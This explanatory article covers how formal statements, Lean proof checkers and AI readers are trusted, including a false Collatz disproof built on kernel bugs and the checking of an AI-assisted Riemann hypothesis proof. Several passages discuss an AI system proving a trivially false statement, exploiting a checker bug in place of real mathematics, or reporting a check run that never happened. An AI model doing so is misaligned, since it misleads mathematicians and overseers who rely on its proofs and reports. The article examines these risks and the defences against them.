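As translators improve, alarms from a fixed judge become less informative. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, d the judge's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. The share of alarms that point to a real error is

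e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

If 90 per cent of wrong translations and 10 per cent of correct ones raise an alarm, 79 per cent of alarms are right when 30 per cent of the translations are wrong. That share falls to 8 per cent when only 1 per cent of the translations are wrong. A person who looks into twelve alarms will then find about one error, and may start to dismiss the alarms.

Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. On the rejected translations that people labelled, any two reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 per cent of the time. In two cases, the majority called a translation faithful, but Lean confirmed that it was wrong. One of these translations was wrong because it had dropped a condition that the statement needs to be true.

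Textbook statements are also easier to formalize than research statements. Mathlib already defines most of what a textbook mentions, and Zhang and colleagues told their agent not to invent definitions. A low error rate on such statements is therefore weak evidence about the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem.

### Years of scrutiny for one statement

The Riemann hypothesis had a reviewed formal statement long before it had a proof. It concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the complex number s has real part above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1, where it goes to infinity. The hypothesis is that ζ(s) equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part ½.

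Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a "somewhat embarrassing episode" with the first version of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib. Loeffler had written, in effect, that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even number, then s has real part ½. In a Twitter discussion after Buzzard announced the work, he and Jordan Ellenberg noticed a problem at s = 1. A function on the complex numbers in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has one at 1, but nobody had chosen it or knew what it was. If it were 0, then s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be trivially false.

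The value at s = 1 came from a convention about division. One step in Mathlib's construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), which becomes 1/0 at s = 1. Lean, like many proof assistants, defines 1/0 as 0, so the infinite term drops out and leaves a finite number. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll showed that this number is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Because the number isn't 0, the first version had been equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but only by luck.

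Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis now explicitly excludes s = 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that tests the statement clause by clause, includes a Lean proof that this exclusion changes nothing. The other exclusion, of negative even numbers, is essential because s = −2 would otherwise be a counterexample.

Loeffler and Stoll warned that an AI system might exploit this kind of oversight. It could prove or disprove an uninteresting special case that whoever wrote the statement had missed, and mathematicians might believe that the system had settled the conjecture. In this example an expert wrote the statement, and other experts found the flaw only because he had published the statement and people were discussing it.

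Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, used Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to decide in a hurry what its main theorem meant. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

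Earlier, one of OpenAI's October papers proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the same Mathlib definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for trickery.

Alpöge's release also contains proofs of three theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes. The statements of these theorems came from the release itself. Two of them cover only points whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. *The Twenty Lines* includes Lean proofs that these functions can have genuine zeros where the real part is exactly 0, so those two statements would have been false if they had used "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0".

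The same text can mean something different when the library it depends on changes. A later, shorter version of the proof uses another version of Mathlib. *The Twenty Lines* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compared the two and found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower-level ones did not, and that he had not formally checked that they were equivalent. Any difference is very unlikely to matter here, but a carefully written certificate would specify the library version as well as the theorem.

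### Ways to check a statement

The best protection is a statement that other people wrote and examined before anyone had a proof. *Formal Conjectures* provides such statements for many open problems, including the magic-square problem that Fukui tried to solve, and asks readers to report or correct wrong formalisations. Fukui suggests turning such collections into a public registry, where anyone could submit a proof and software would check whether it proves the registered statement. The people who write the statements would then have much of a referee's responsibility. But a paper that introduces new objects, as many do, cannot use a statement from a registry.

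Comparator and similar tools do the mechanical part of this work by matching the proved theorem, including the definitions it uses, against the statement in a separate challenge file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a separately written tool matched all five of the release's main theorems to a challenge file.

A match confirms only the statement in the challenge file. For paper 194, OpenAI's challenge file states Corollary 5.4, so a successful comparison would confirm the corollary but leave Lech's conjecture unchecked. A challenge file written by the author is still useful because it lets people read the statement. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's August release came with an index of twelve formal theorems, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages. The index listed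 their review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that software had reviewed them.

For new definitions, authors can prove sanity theorems, which are known facts that should hold if the definition is right. Mathlib has many for the zeta function, including Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6. Only one function equals the infinite sum where the real part of s is above 1 and is complex differentiable everywhere except s = 1. Mathlib includes proofs that its function has both properties, so the definition can be wrong only at s = 1, which is where Buzzard and Ellenberg found the problem. Few definitions have such a complete test, but for a sporadic group, an author could prove that it is simple and has the right number of elements, which would catch many mistakes.

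It also helps to derive a consequence in simpler terms. Fukui reports that Sutherland connected Alpöge's theorem to two inequalities about whole numbers, due to Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias, that are equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Lagarias's inequality says that the divisors of any positive whole number n add up to at most

H + eᴴ log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For n = 6 the divisors add up to 12, and the bound is about 12.8. A reader can check what this inequality means without trusting anyone's definition of the zeta function.

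For ordinary papers the main remedy is careful reading, which AI readers can help with. In *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalising research papers, an agent goes through the English theorem clause by clause and finds the code that expresses each object, condition and conclusion. It then checks the code for anything that is not in the English, such as an extra assumption or a fixed value where the theorem covers all values. According to the agent's instructions, people usually skip this second check.

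Some researchers instead have a model translate the formal statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. This can hide an error when the prose is ambiguous. A model could correctly translate Buzzard's false statement as "for all natural numbers x, y and z", but a reader who starts the natural numbers at 1 would see nothing wrong.

Libraries now differ in who does this reading. People review what goes into Mathlib, whereas Lean Pool relies on automatic checks and the judgement of language models to grow faster. *The Faithfulness Gap* warns that a mistranslated theorem in a library can spread into later work. This is less serious than it sounds for fully formal work, because a proved lemma is true exactly as written and later proofs can use it only in that form. The greater risks are that a wrong definition ends up in the statement of a later theorem, or that somebody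 cites a theorem by name without reading the code.

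## Faults in proof checkers, and how the Riemann hypothesis proof was checked

A correct formal statement is no protection against a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. People had found very few such bugs in Lean before the summer of 2026, when they found about ten in a month, most with the help of AI. Three months later, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that only software had read in full.

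### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is an independent checker, a separately written program that rechecks proofs exported from Lean. Chris Bailey wrote it in Rust, whereas the official kernel is in C++.

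Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that cannot be true. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same trick could have "proved" or "disproved" any conjecture. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

The disproof depended on two unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's kernel dropped some parts of certain complicated type definitions before checking them. Nanoda did check those parts, but a version from the previous week failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof contained such an expression in a part that Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the up-to-date version no longer had it.

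A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its code was ported from the kernel. This is a clear case of shared errors, which are mistakes that two referees tend to miss together. Because of them, a second referee adds less assurance than it seems to.

Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who relies on a second checker. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in 100, and their misses are unrelated, about one bad proof in 10,000 will get past both. That calculation works for honest mistakes, but not for an author, human or AI, who can run both checkers privately and keep trying until a bad proof passes.

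### The bug hunt that followed

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more faults in Lean's kernel. De Moura lists six fixes that had resulted from this search by 1 August. More fixes followed in Lean version 4.33.1. Its release notes, published on 21 August (Lean, 2026), describe several faults and how other checkers handled them.

| Fault in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
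|---|---|
| Parts of some definitions went unchecked (the Collatz case) | Old version accepted the false proof |
| Six programming mistakes found with OpenAI's help | Rejected all six |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs |
| A test misjudged whether an expression was a statement | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory corruption on machines with plenty of free memory | Not affected |

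The developers had to fix the faulty test for statements twice, because another file contained a copy of the old code. They also updated the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, since older versions could give wrong answers in rare cases.

Proof assistants other than Lean have had similar faults. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), a blog post about the Collatz episode, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, which Paulson helped to create, and several in Rocq that came from the way its kernel handles recursive functions.

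### Is a second checker worth having?

Paulson doubts the usual justification for storing finished proofs, which is that other programs can recheck them. Lean stores each one as a proof term, which can be enormous. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, independent rechecking also failed to catch the error.

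Paulson's alternative dates from the 1970s, when Robin Milner designed a programming language in which only the kernel's functions can create an object of type "theorem". The rest of the program can obtain theorems only by calling those functions, so there is no need to keep the proof afterwards. Paulson also wants the kernel to assume as little as possible. HOL Light and Isabelle construct recursive functions and complicated data types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Lean and Rocq have rules for these in the kernel itself, which is where the Collatz bug was.

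De Moura's postmortem came out two days after Paulson's post and contains some of the evidence that Paulson said was missing. If each fix counts as one fault, nanoda would have stopped eight of the ten in the table. That is a useful detection rate for a program that is free to run, but it overstates how reliable nanoda is, because the people who built these false proofs were trying to get past the official kernel, not nanoda. Paulson's narrower point still holds. Nobody had submitted any of the six as a genuine theorem, so nanoda has still not caught a false result that mathematicians were about to believe.

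A better argument for stored proofs is that people can write new checkers later and run them on proofs exported today. On the other question, Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position. They are simplifying the rules that the kernel has to implement, and de Moura expects even simpler kernels to follow.

### Whether AI systems cheat this way

A system that has to produce a formal proof could look for a bug in the checker instead of doing the mathematics. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, calls this concern theoretical. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. The false proofs that OpenAI agents produced in August are consistent with this, since finding faults was the purpose of the exercise.

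The Collatz disproof is harder to classify because De Moura's account does not make clear what Kumar had asked the model to do. Breitner's remark is also only one well-placed person's experience, and it can cover only attempts that came to light. People notice a disproof of Collatz at once because the conjecture is famous and nobody expected it to fail, but a plausible false lemma in a dull paper, proved through the same bug, might pass for an ordinary success.

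So the Lean manual's advice to treat unreviewed AI proofs as hostile seems right even if no AI system has ever written a hostile proof. Following it takes some computing time, but the check then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the author.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Finding bugs one at a time never shows that none are left. Breitner wanted a verified checker, one mathematically proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but his proof didn't yet cover the part of the kernel where the Collatz bug was.

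On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to help with something that looked easier, a checker that would justify each of its steps by proving the corresponding fact in set theory. The program might contain many mistakes, but any proof it accepted would be correct. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but writing out all the justifications made it too slow to be practical, and Breitner gave up on it. One piece was worth keeping, a tool that builds Lean's complicated data types out of five basic ones, much as Paulson recommends.

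The verified checker that came out of this work is called con-leche. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote the program and the proof that it is consistent, "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. The program is written in Lean, so people can state and prove theorems about it there.

The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to every type, and to every value of that type a member of the set. Because Lean treats proofs as values, a proof of a statement has to correspond to a member of the statement's set. The set for `False` is empty. If con-leche ever accepted a proof of `False`, the model would need a member of the empty set, and there isn't one. Con-leche therefore cannot accept such a proof, provided that several things hold:

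- The set theory used for the model is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.
- The official Lean kernel was right to accept the consistency proof.
- The formal statement of con-leche's theorem means what its readers take it to mean.
- Lean's compiler turned the code into a program that does what the code says, and the support software that runs alongside it works.

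The second condition relies on the official kernel, whose bugs made con-leche necessary, but the risk from this circularity is limited. A false theorem could get through this way only if con-leche had a real bug and the argument that it has none contained a mistake that the kernel missed. Kernel bugs unrelated to that argument do no harm here. Readers can also check the consistency proof with nanoda or another checker.

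De Moura thinks any remaining fault is most likely to be in the last condition, and Breitner built a second checker, con-ron, to address it. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking method. The two programs go through different compilers, so a compiler fault could make both accept a wrong proof only if Lean's and Rust's compilers failed in compatible ways on the same input.

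DeMillo and Lipton objected that every checker needs another checker. With con-leche and con-ron, the chain of checkers ends in two assumptions. The first is that a set theory is consistent. If it isn't, mathematicians will have more serious problems than a wrong answer from Lean. The second is that ordinary computers ran their programs correctly, which people can test by running the check again on other machines. Somebody also has to read and understand a theorem about con-leche, so the process still depends on human judgement. But people need to make that judgement only once, and it then applies to every proof that con-leche checks.

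Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and it needs 69 per cent as many instructions as the official kernel. Both verified checkers now come with Lean, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

### A proof that nobody had read

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which many mathematicians call the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In the four-page announcement, Alpöge says he found the argument with Claude over about six weeks and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he decided it would be inappropriate to post it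 and released only the Lean code.

The code has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray's web page for browsing the files on a map. It is about seven times the size of Mathlib and has almost no comments. A referee who read one line per second without stopping would need 201 days to read it all.

Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard had published his post on Xena about what "checked in Lean" should mean for AI-generated code. It sets out four questions, and they work as a procedure:

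1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Alpöge's main theorem on the Riemann hypothesis itself uses the definition in Mathlib, so mathematicians had settled long before his announcement that the formal statement means what it should. The other four main theorems, which concern Dirichlet L-functions, needed a fresh reading. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, states these four theorems and explains why they mean what they should. The theorems don't cover the wider families of L-functions to which people sometimes extend the hypothesis.

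### Compiling 17 million lines

A mathematician with an ordinary computer may be unable to answer Question 2, trivial as it sounds. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

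On the day of the announcement, Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files the proof uses with the official ones and found them identical byte for byte. This rules out a doctored library, in which the definition of the Riemann hypothesis might look right but mean something else.

Compiling this proof also produces the export, a 61-gigabyte plain data file that contains every definition and proof term in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced in a joint statement on 21 November that dozens of people had built the code and got the same file. One of these builds ran in a sandbox with no network access, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The file matters because a checker can read it without running anything Claude wrote, and that code might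 do something it shouldn't.

### Matching the statement

Question 3 is separate from question 1 because a person may read the right statement on the screen while the code proves a different one. An author could change what a symbol means, or slip in an extra axiom, somewhere in the 17 million lines. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, matched the main theorems to a separate file of statements. Con-leche's comparison covered 51,692 definitions and other items that those statements depend on.

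Sutherland also listed the axioms. All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. The code declares no axioms of its own, so a reader doesn't have to judge whether an extra assumption is harmless.

### Which checkers accepted the proof

For question 4, people ran the proof through every checker that could handle it. The table combines results from Sutherland's page with the position on 22 November that Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The last column is for a much shorter version of the proof, which Anthropic researchers released on 25 November and Rubinstein's group checked.

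| Checker | Original proof | Running time on the original | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Finished about 18:17 UTC, 20 November | Accepted |
| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Accepted |
| con-leche | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC, 20 November | Accepted |
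| con-ron | Accepted by 22 November | | Accepted |
| Official kernel, on the whole export | Still running on 22 November | Many hours, on one thread | Accepted |
| Hardened official kernel, on the whole export | Still running on 22 November | Many hours, on one thread | Accepted |

The hardened kernel is the official one with extra protection against memory faults. If something corrupts its memory, it should stop instead of giving a wrong answer. The whole run on the shorter version, with six kernels and the comparison of statements, took five hours.

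A few checks ended in neither acceptance nor rejection. Lean4lean stopped on five files that exceeded its default limit on computing steps, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of the types it uses, though a newer version of con-leche did support it. Neither outcome is evidence of a mistake in the proof, but a person who saw only "failed" in a log, or an AI agent summarising the log, could easily think it was.

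The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had already checked the export, but Maier reports that this run was still going a day later. The official kernel had by then accepted every file separately, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the case for the proof. Buzzard was more cautious and said he was waiting for comparator to finish, including its kernel stages. Comparator finished checking the shorter version on 26 November and accepted the proof.

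The two organisations also wrote that, if set theory is consistent, both verified checkers "cannot accept a false proof". A month earlier, de Moura had written more cautiously that con-leche is "not bulletproof" because of the compiler and the software that runs it. Even so, this proof had far more protection than the Collatz disproof. Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, the release that fixed the August bugs. To get a false theorem past all these programs, an author would have needed matching faults in an official kernel that had just been searched for bugs, in nanoda, in lean4lean and in two checkers whose method had been proved correct. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and the checks are better evidence of that than a referee's report could be.

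These checks are public, but their memory and disk requirements limit who can rerun them. Comparator needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory for the full export and 70 gigabytes of disk space. De Moura warns that the present method won't scale. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

### Shrinking the proof

Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the final theorems never use. They could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled, as Jay (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). They also found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the code. Most of the rest builds the tools that argument needs, including well-established theories that Mathlib lacked.

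Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude instead of trimming it. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, or about 113,000 with comments and blank lines, less than 1 per cent of the original. Another edition, meant for human readers, has about 300,000 lines of code and a good deal of explanation. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact edition takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled.

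The rewrite is itself useful evidence. Its theorem statements are identical to the original ones, so nobody had to vet them again. But Sernau's team started from Alpöge's argument, so the rewrite is not the kind of independent proof that impressed De Millo and colleagues.

### The first guides for human readers

A kernel's approval leaves mathematicians with no idea why the theorem is true. The first attempts at an explanation appeared within a day or two. An illustrated online atlas by nasqret (2026), *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. Its centre is a sum over prime powers:

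G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size, so G measures how far the primes deviate from their average behaviour. A zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to G(y) whose height grows like y to the power β. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no wave grows faster than √y.

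The harder half of the proof combines sums of this kind and shows that the result stays below roughly √x throughout certain ranges of x, from Y to Y to the power 3/2, for arbitrarily large Y. Alpöge and Claude used chains of about √x steps from an advanced part of number theory in this half. The easier half uses calculus to show that a zero with real part above ½ would break that bound. Apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers, any zeros off the line where the real part is ½ come in pairs, one on each side, so ruling out zeros to the right of the line also rules them out to the left.

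Kernels have also checked the easier half separately, with the bound as an explicit hypothesis. A mathematician can therefore study that half alone, knowing that it depends on the other half only for the bound.

Rubinstein's guide goes further into the hard half. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and it had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein calls it a working draft and says which parts rest on the Lean code, so a reader can't mistake it for a human proof. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and expects the argument to become much shorter.

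### Where AI acted, and what people still have to trust

AI took part in nearly every stage, including the checking.

| Stage | What AI did | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the argument | Claude worked it out with Alpöge | Nothing, if the checks are sound |
| Writing the Lean code | Claude and Alpöge formalised the argument | That the statements and their definitions mean what mathematicians intend |
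| Looking for kernel bugs | OpenAI's models found several | That the remaining bugs don't affect this proof |
| Building con-leche | Claude wrote the program and its consistency proof | The theorem about con-leche, the kernel that checked it, the set theory and Lean's compiler |
| Building con-ron | AI translated con-leche into Rust | Aeneas and Rust's compiler |
| Running the checks | Claude Code ran them for Sutherland and for Rubinstein | That the logs describe real runs on the right files |
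| Shortening the proof | Claude rewrote it with Sernau's team | The same statements and checkers as for the original |
| Explaining the proof | Claude, Codex and Gemini helped to write Rubinstein's guide | The mathematics in the prose, which no kernel has checked |

The table lists Claude as the prover, as the builder of two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, and as the assistant that ran them. If one person had filled all those roles, an editor would want someone else to check the work. Bailey's nanoda and Carneiro's lean4lean accepted the proof, as did the official kernel, file by file. A sceptic can therefore disregard con-leche and con-ron and still have three acceptances, although only those two had finished proofs of correctness. Volunteers also report that two further kernels, written in C# and Java, accepted the whole proof.

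Running the checks is the easiest stage to overlook. An agent that runs a checker may use the wrong file, misread a warning or report a success that never happened, and the kernel would not prevent these errors. Sutherland published the logs, the exported proof and a digital fingerprint of each file, and Rubinstein published his scripts, so anyone can confirm that a downloaded file is the right one and repeat the check without Claude. For the compact edition, this takes an afternoon on a good desktop computer.

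## How well AI models find errors in written proofs

Most papers come without a formal proof that a kernel could check, so an AI referee must read the written proof. Several tests have measured how many errors the models find, and the results range from dismal to impressive, depending on the model, the prompt and where the errors came from. Far fewer tests have measured how often the models raise false alarms.

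### Running an AI reader

The simplest method is to upload a paper and ask a chatbot whether a particular proof is correct. *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, by the blogger lennxa, quotes a report in *Nature* by Elizabeth Gibney on two larger systems, the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError. Their software extracts the contents of a paper and gives a language model a long prompt that describes the paper and lists the kinds of error to look for. The model may read the paper several times, to look for a different kind of error each time or to cross-check its findings. Checking a paper costs between 15 cents and a few dollars.

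Repeating the search helps if each run misses different things. If one run finds a given error with probability q, and the runs are unrelated, then k runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a single run has a 20 per cent chance of finding an error, at least one of eight independent runs will find it 83 per cent of the time. False alarms also accumulate. A model that wrongly flags a correct paper in 10 per cent of single runs will flag it at least once in eight runs 57 per cent of the time. A person or a second model therefore has to check the merged reports.

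*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, tested early AI readers on 83 published scientific papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of them, and only 6.1 per cent of its error reports were correct. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors twice.

Two econometricians say in *AI in Econometric Theory* (2026) that models started helping them check proofs in 2025, before the models were useful for writing proofs. When GPT-6 Astra proved a result for them in 2026, they used AI to verify the proof, but both also reviewed it carefully themselves.

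### 717 known defects in 200 preprints

The largest test on mathematics papers is MathErrataBench, which the K2 Team (2026) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes in *K2-Horizon*. Authors often upload corrected versions of their papers to arXiv. The team took the uncorrected versions of 200 papers, mostly in numerical analysis, and used the later corrections to list 717 defects, excluding typos and routine omitted algebra. The team rated 47 of the defects as serious, meaning that a full repair would require an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, if it was possible at all.

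Eleven models each read every paper once and returned a list of problems. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked each list for the known defects.

| Model | Defects found | Serious defects found | Papers with every defect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
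| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 68.1% | 17.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 36.8% | 63.8% | 14.0% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 35.7% | 55.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 57.4% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious defects, but the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The K2 Team decided not to penalise extra reports because the list of 717 known defects is incomplete, and an extra report might identify a real error that the authors never corrected. Astra made about 15 reports per paper, or some 3,000 in total, and found 555 of the known defects. The other roughly 2,400 reports could be real errors or false alarms. The other models made between 2 and 7 reports per paper. Claude Opus 5.5 found 386 of the defects with at most 1,400 reports, so some of Astra's lead may come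 from reporting more.

A smaller problem is that the judge comes from the same company as Astra and Sol, and the team did not measure whether it is biased towards them. Another is that Sol and Fable 5.1 ran at a medium reasoning setting, while most of the other models ran at their maximum setting.

An editor would also want to know how serious each error is. Each model gave the right severity and identified the affected part of the paper for only 41 to 56 per cent of the defects it found. Astra did both for every known defect in only 12 per cent of the papers. A report that lists a fatal flaw as one of fifteen minor complaints is better than nothing, but a busy editor could easily miss the flaw.

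### Accepting or rejecting a whole proof

In other tests, the model has to decide whether a proof is valid, which makes false alarms easy to count. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting with a much smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) tests a step-by-step agent on 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs.

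| AI reader | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 112 | 95 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 251 | 17 |
| Step-by-step agent | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

The first two rows come from the same test. Intern looks like the better reader to an author with a correct proof, because it rarely rejects one. It is a much worse guard, since it let through more than twice as many invalid proofs. (The two papers also use "false negative" in opposite senses. In *AdvancedMathBench* it is a valid proof that the model rejects, and in the June paper it is an invalid proof that the model accepts.)

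The June study first tried more ordinary readers. GPT-5.4 and the coding model Codex 5.4 read the whole proof, and another version went through it sentence by sentence. All three repeatedly approved the same invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. Running them again did not help, because they made the same mistakes each time. The formula for repeated runs fails in this case, and an editor who merges eight reports still gets the same wrong answer.

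The step-by-step agent checks the outside theorems that a proof relies on and re-examines any suspected flaw before reporting it. It caught the fatal error in all ten invalid proofs. It approved eight of the eleven valid ones and didn't declare any valid proof flawed without good reason. That is a big improvement over plain GPT-5.4, but ten proofs is a tiny sample. A reader that detects 74 per cent of fatal errors on average would catch all ten about once in 20 attempts.

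### Four economics papers with known errors

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, the economist Toda (2026) tested models on a task closer to a referee's. He chose four published theory papers containing errors he had helped find or correct. He gave each paper to several models, asked about a key result, and argued with the models that missed the problem. The table gives the models' first answers.

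| Paper | Correction or critique | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Working paper 2025, published 2026 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | 2023 | Missed | Called the proof "essentially correct" | Found |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | 2025 | Missed | Found | Found |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | 2020 | Missed | Missed | Found |

Gemini means the free 3.5 Flash model, except on the last paper, where a disappointed Toda switched to 3.1 Pro.

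The proof in Kocherlakota's paper wrongly assumed that if a sequence of numbers does not converge, it must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample. It keeps swinging between −1 and 1, but ever more slowly, so the steps between neighbouring terms shrink to zero. ChatGPT found this flaw from the first prompt, gave a similar counterexample, and then proved the original result in a way that Toda thought more elegant than his own published correction.

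The error in Tirole's paper was harder to find. Tirole is a Nobel laureate, his paper has over 2,000 citations, and the error lasted more than 40 years. In the proof, he infers that when one quantity in the model shrinks to zero, the interest rate must approach the value it would have in a simpler economy. This doesn't follow, because the interest rate could instead grow without limit while the economy's capital dwindles to nothing. Every model's first answer was that the result was correct. ChatGPT pointed out a missing argument elsewhere in the proof, but it accepted the faulty step until Toda asked why it was true. It then agreed that the step was unjustified and, after several more prompts, produced a full counterexample. Gemini gave one bad argument after another for the step and conceded the error only when Toda uploaded his own paper.

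In Toda's tests, ChatGPT found the errors in two proofs from a single prompt, though the prompts helped by telling it which proposition to check. Toda's claim in his abstract that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance is therefore too broad, although it holds for Tirole's paper. Toda also had no correct papers for comparison. Models tend to back down when a user objects, so it would be useful to know whether ChatGPT would also have abandoned a valid step if an economist had questioned it three times.

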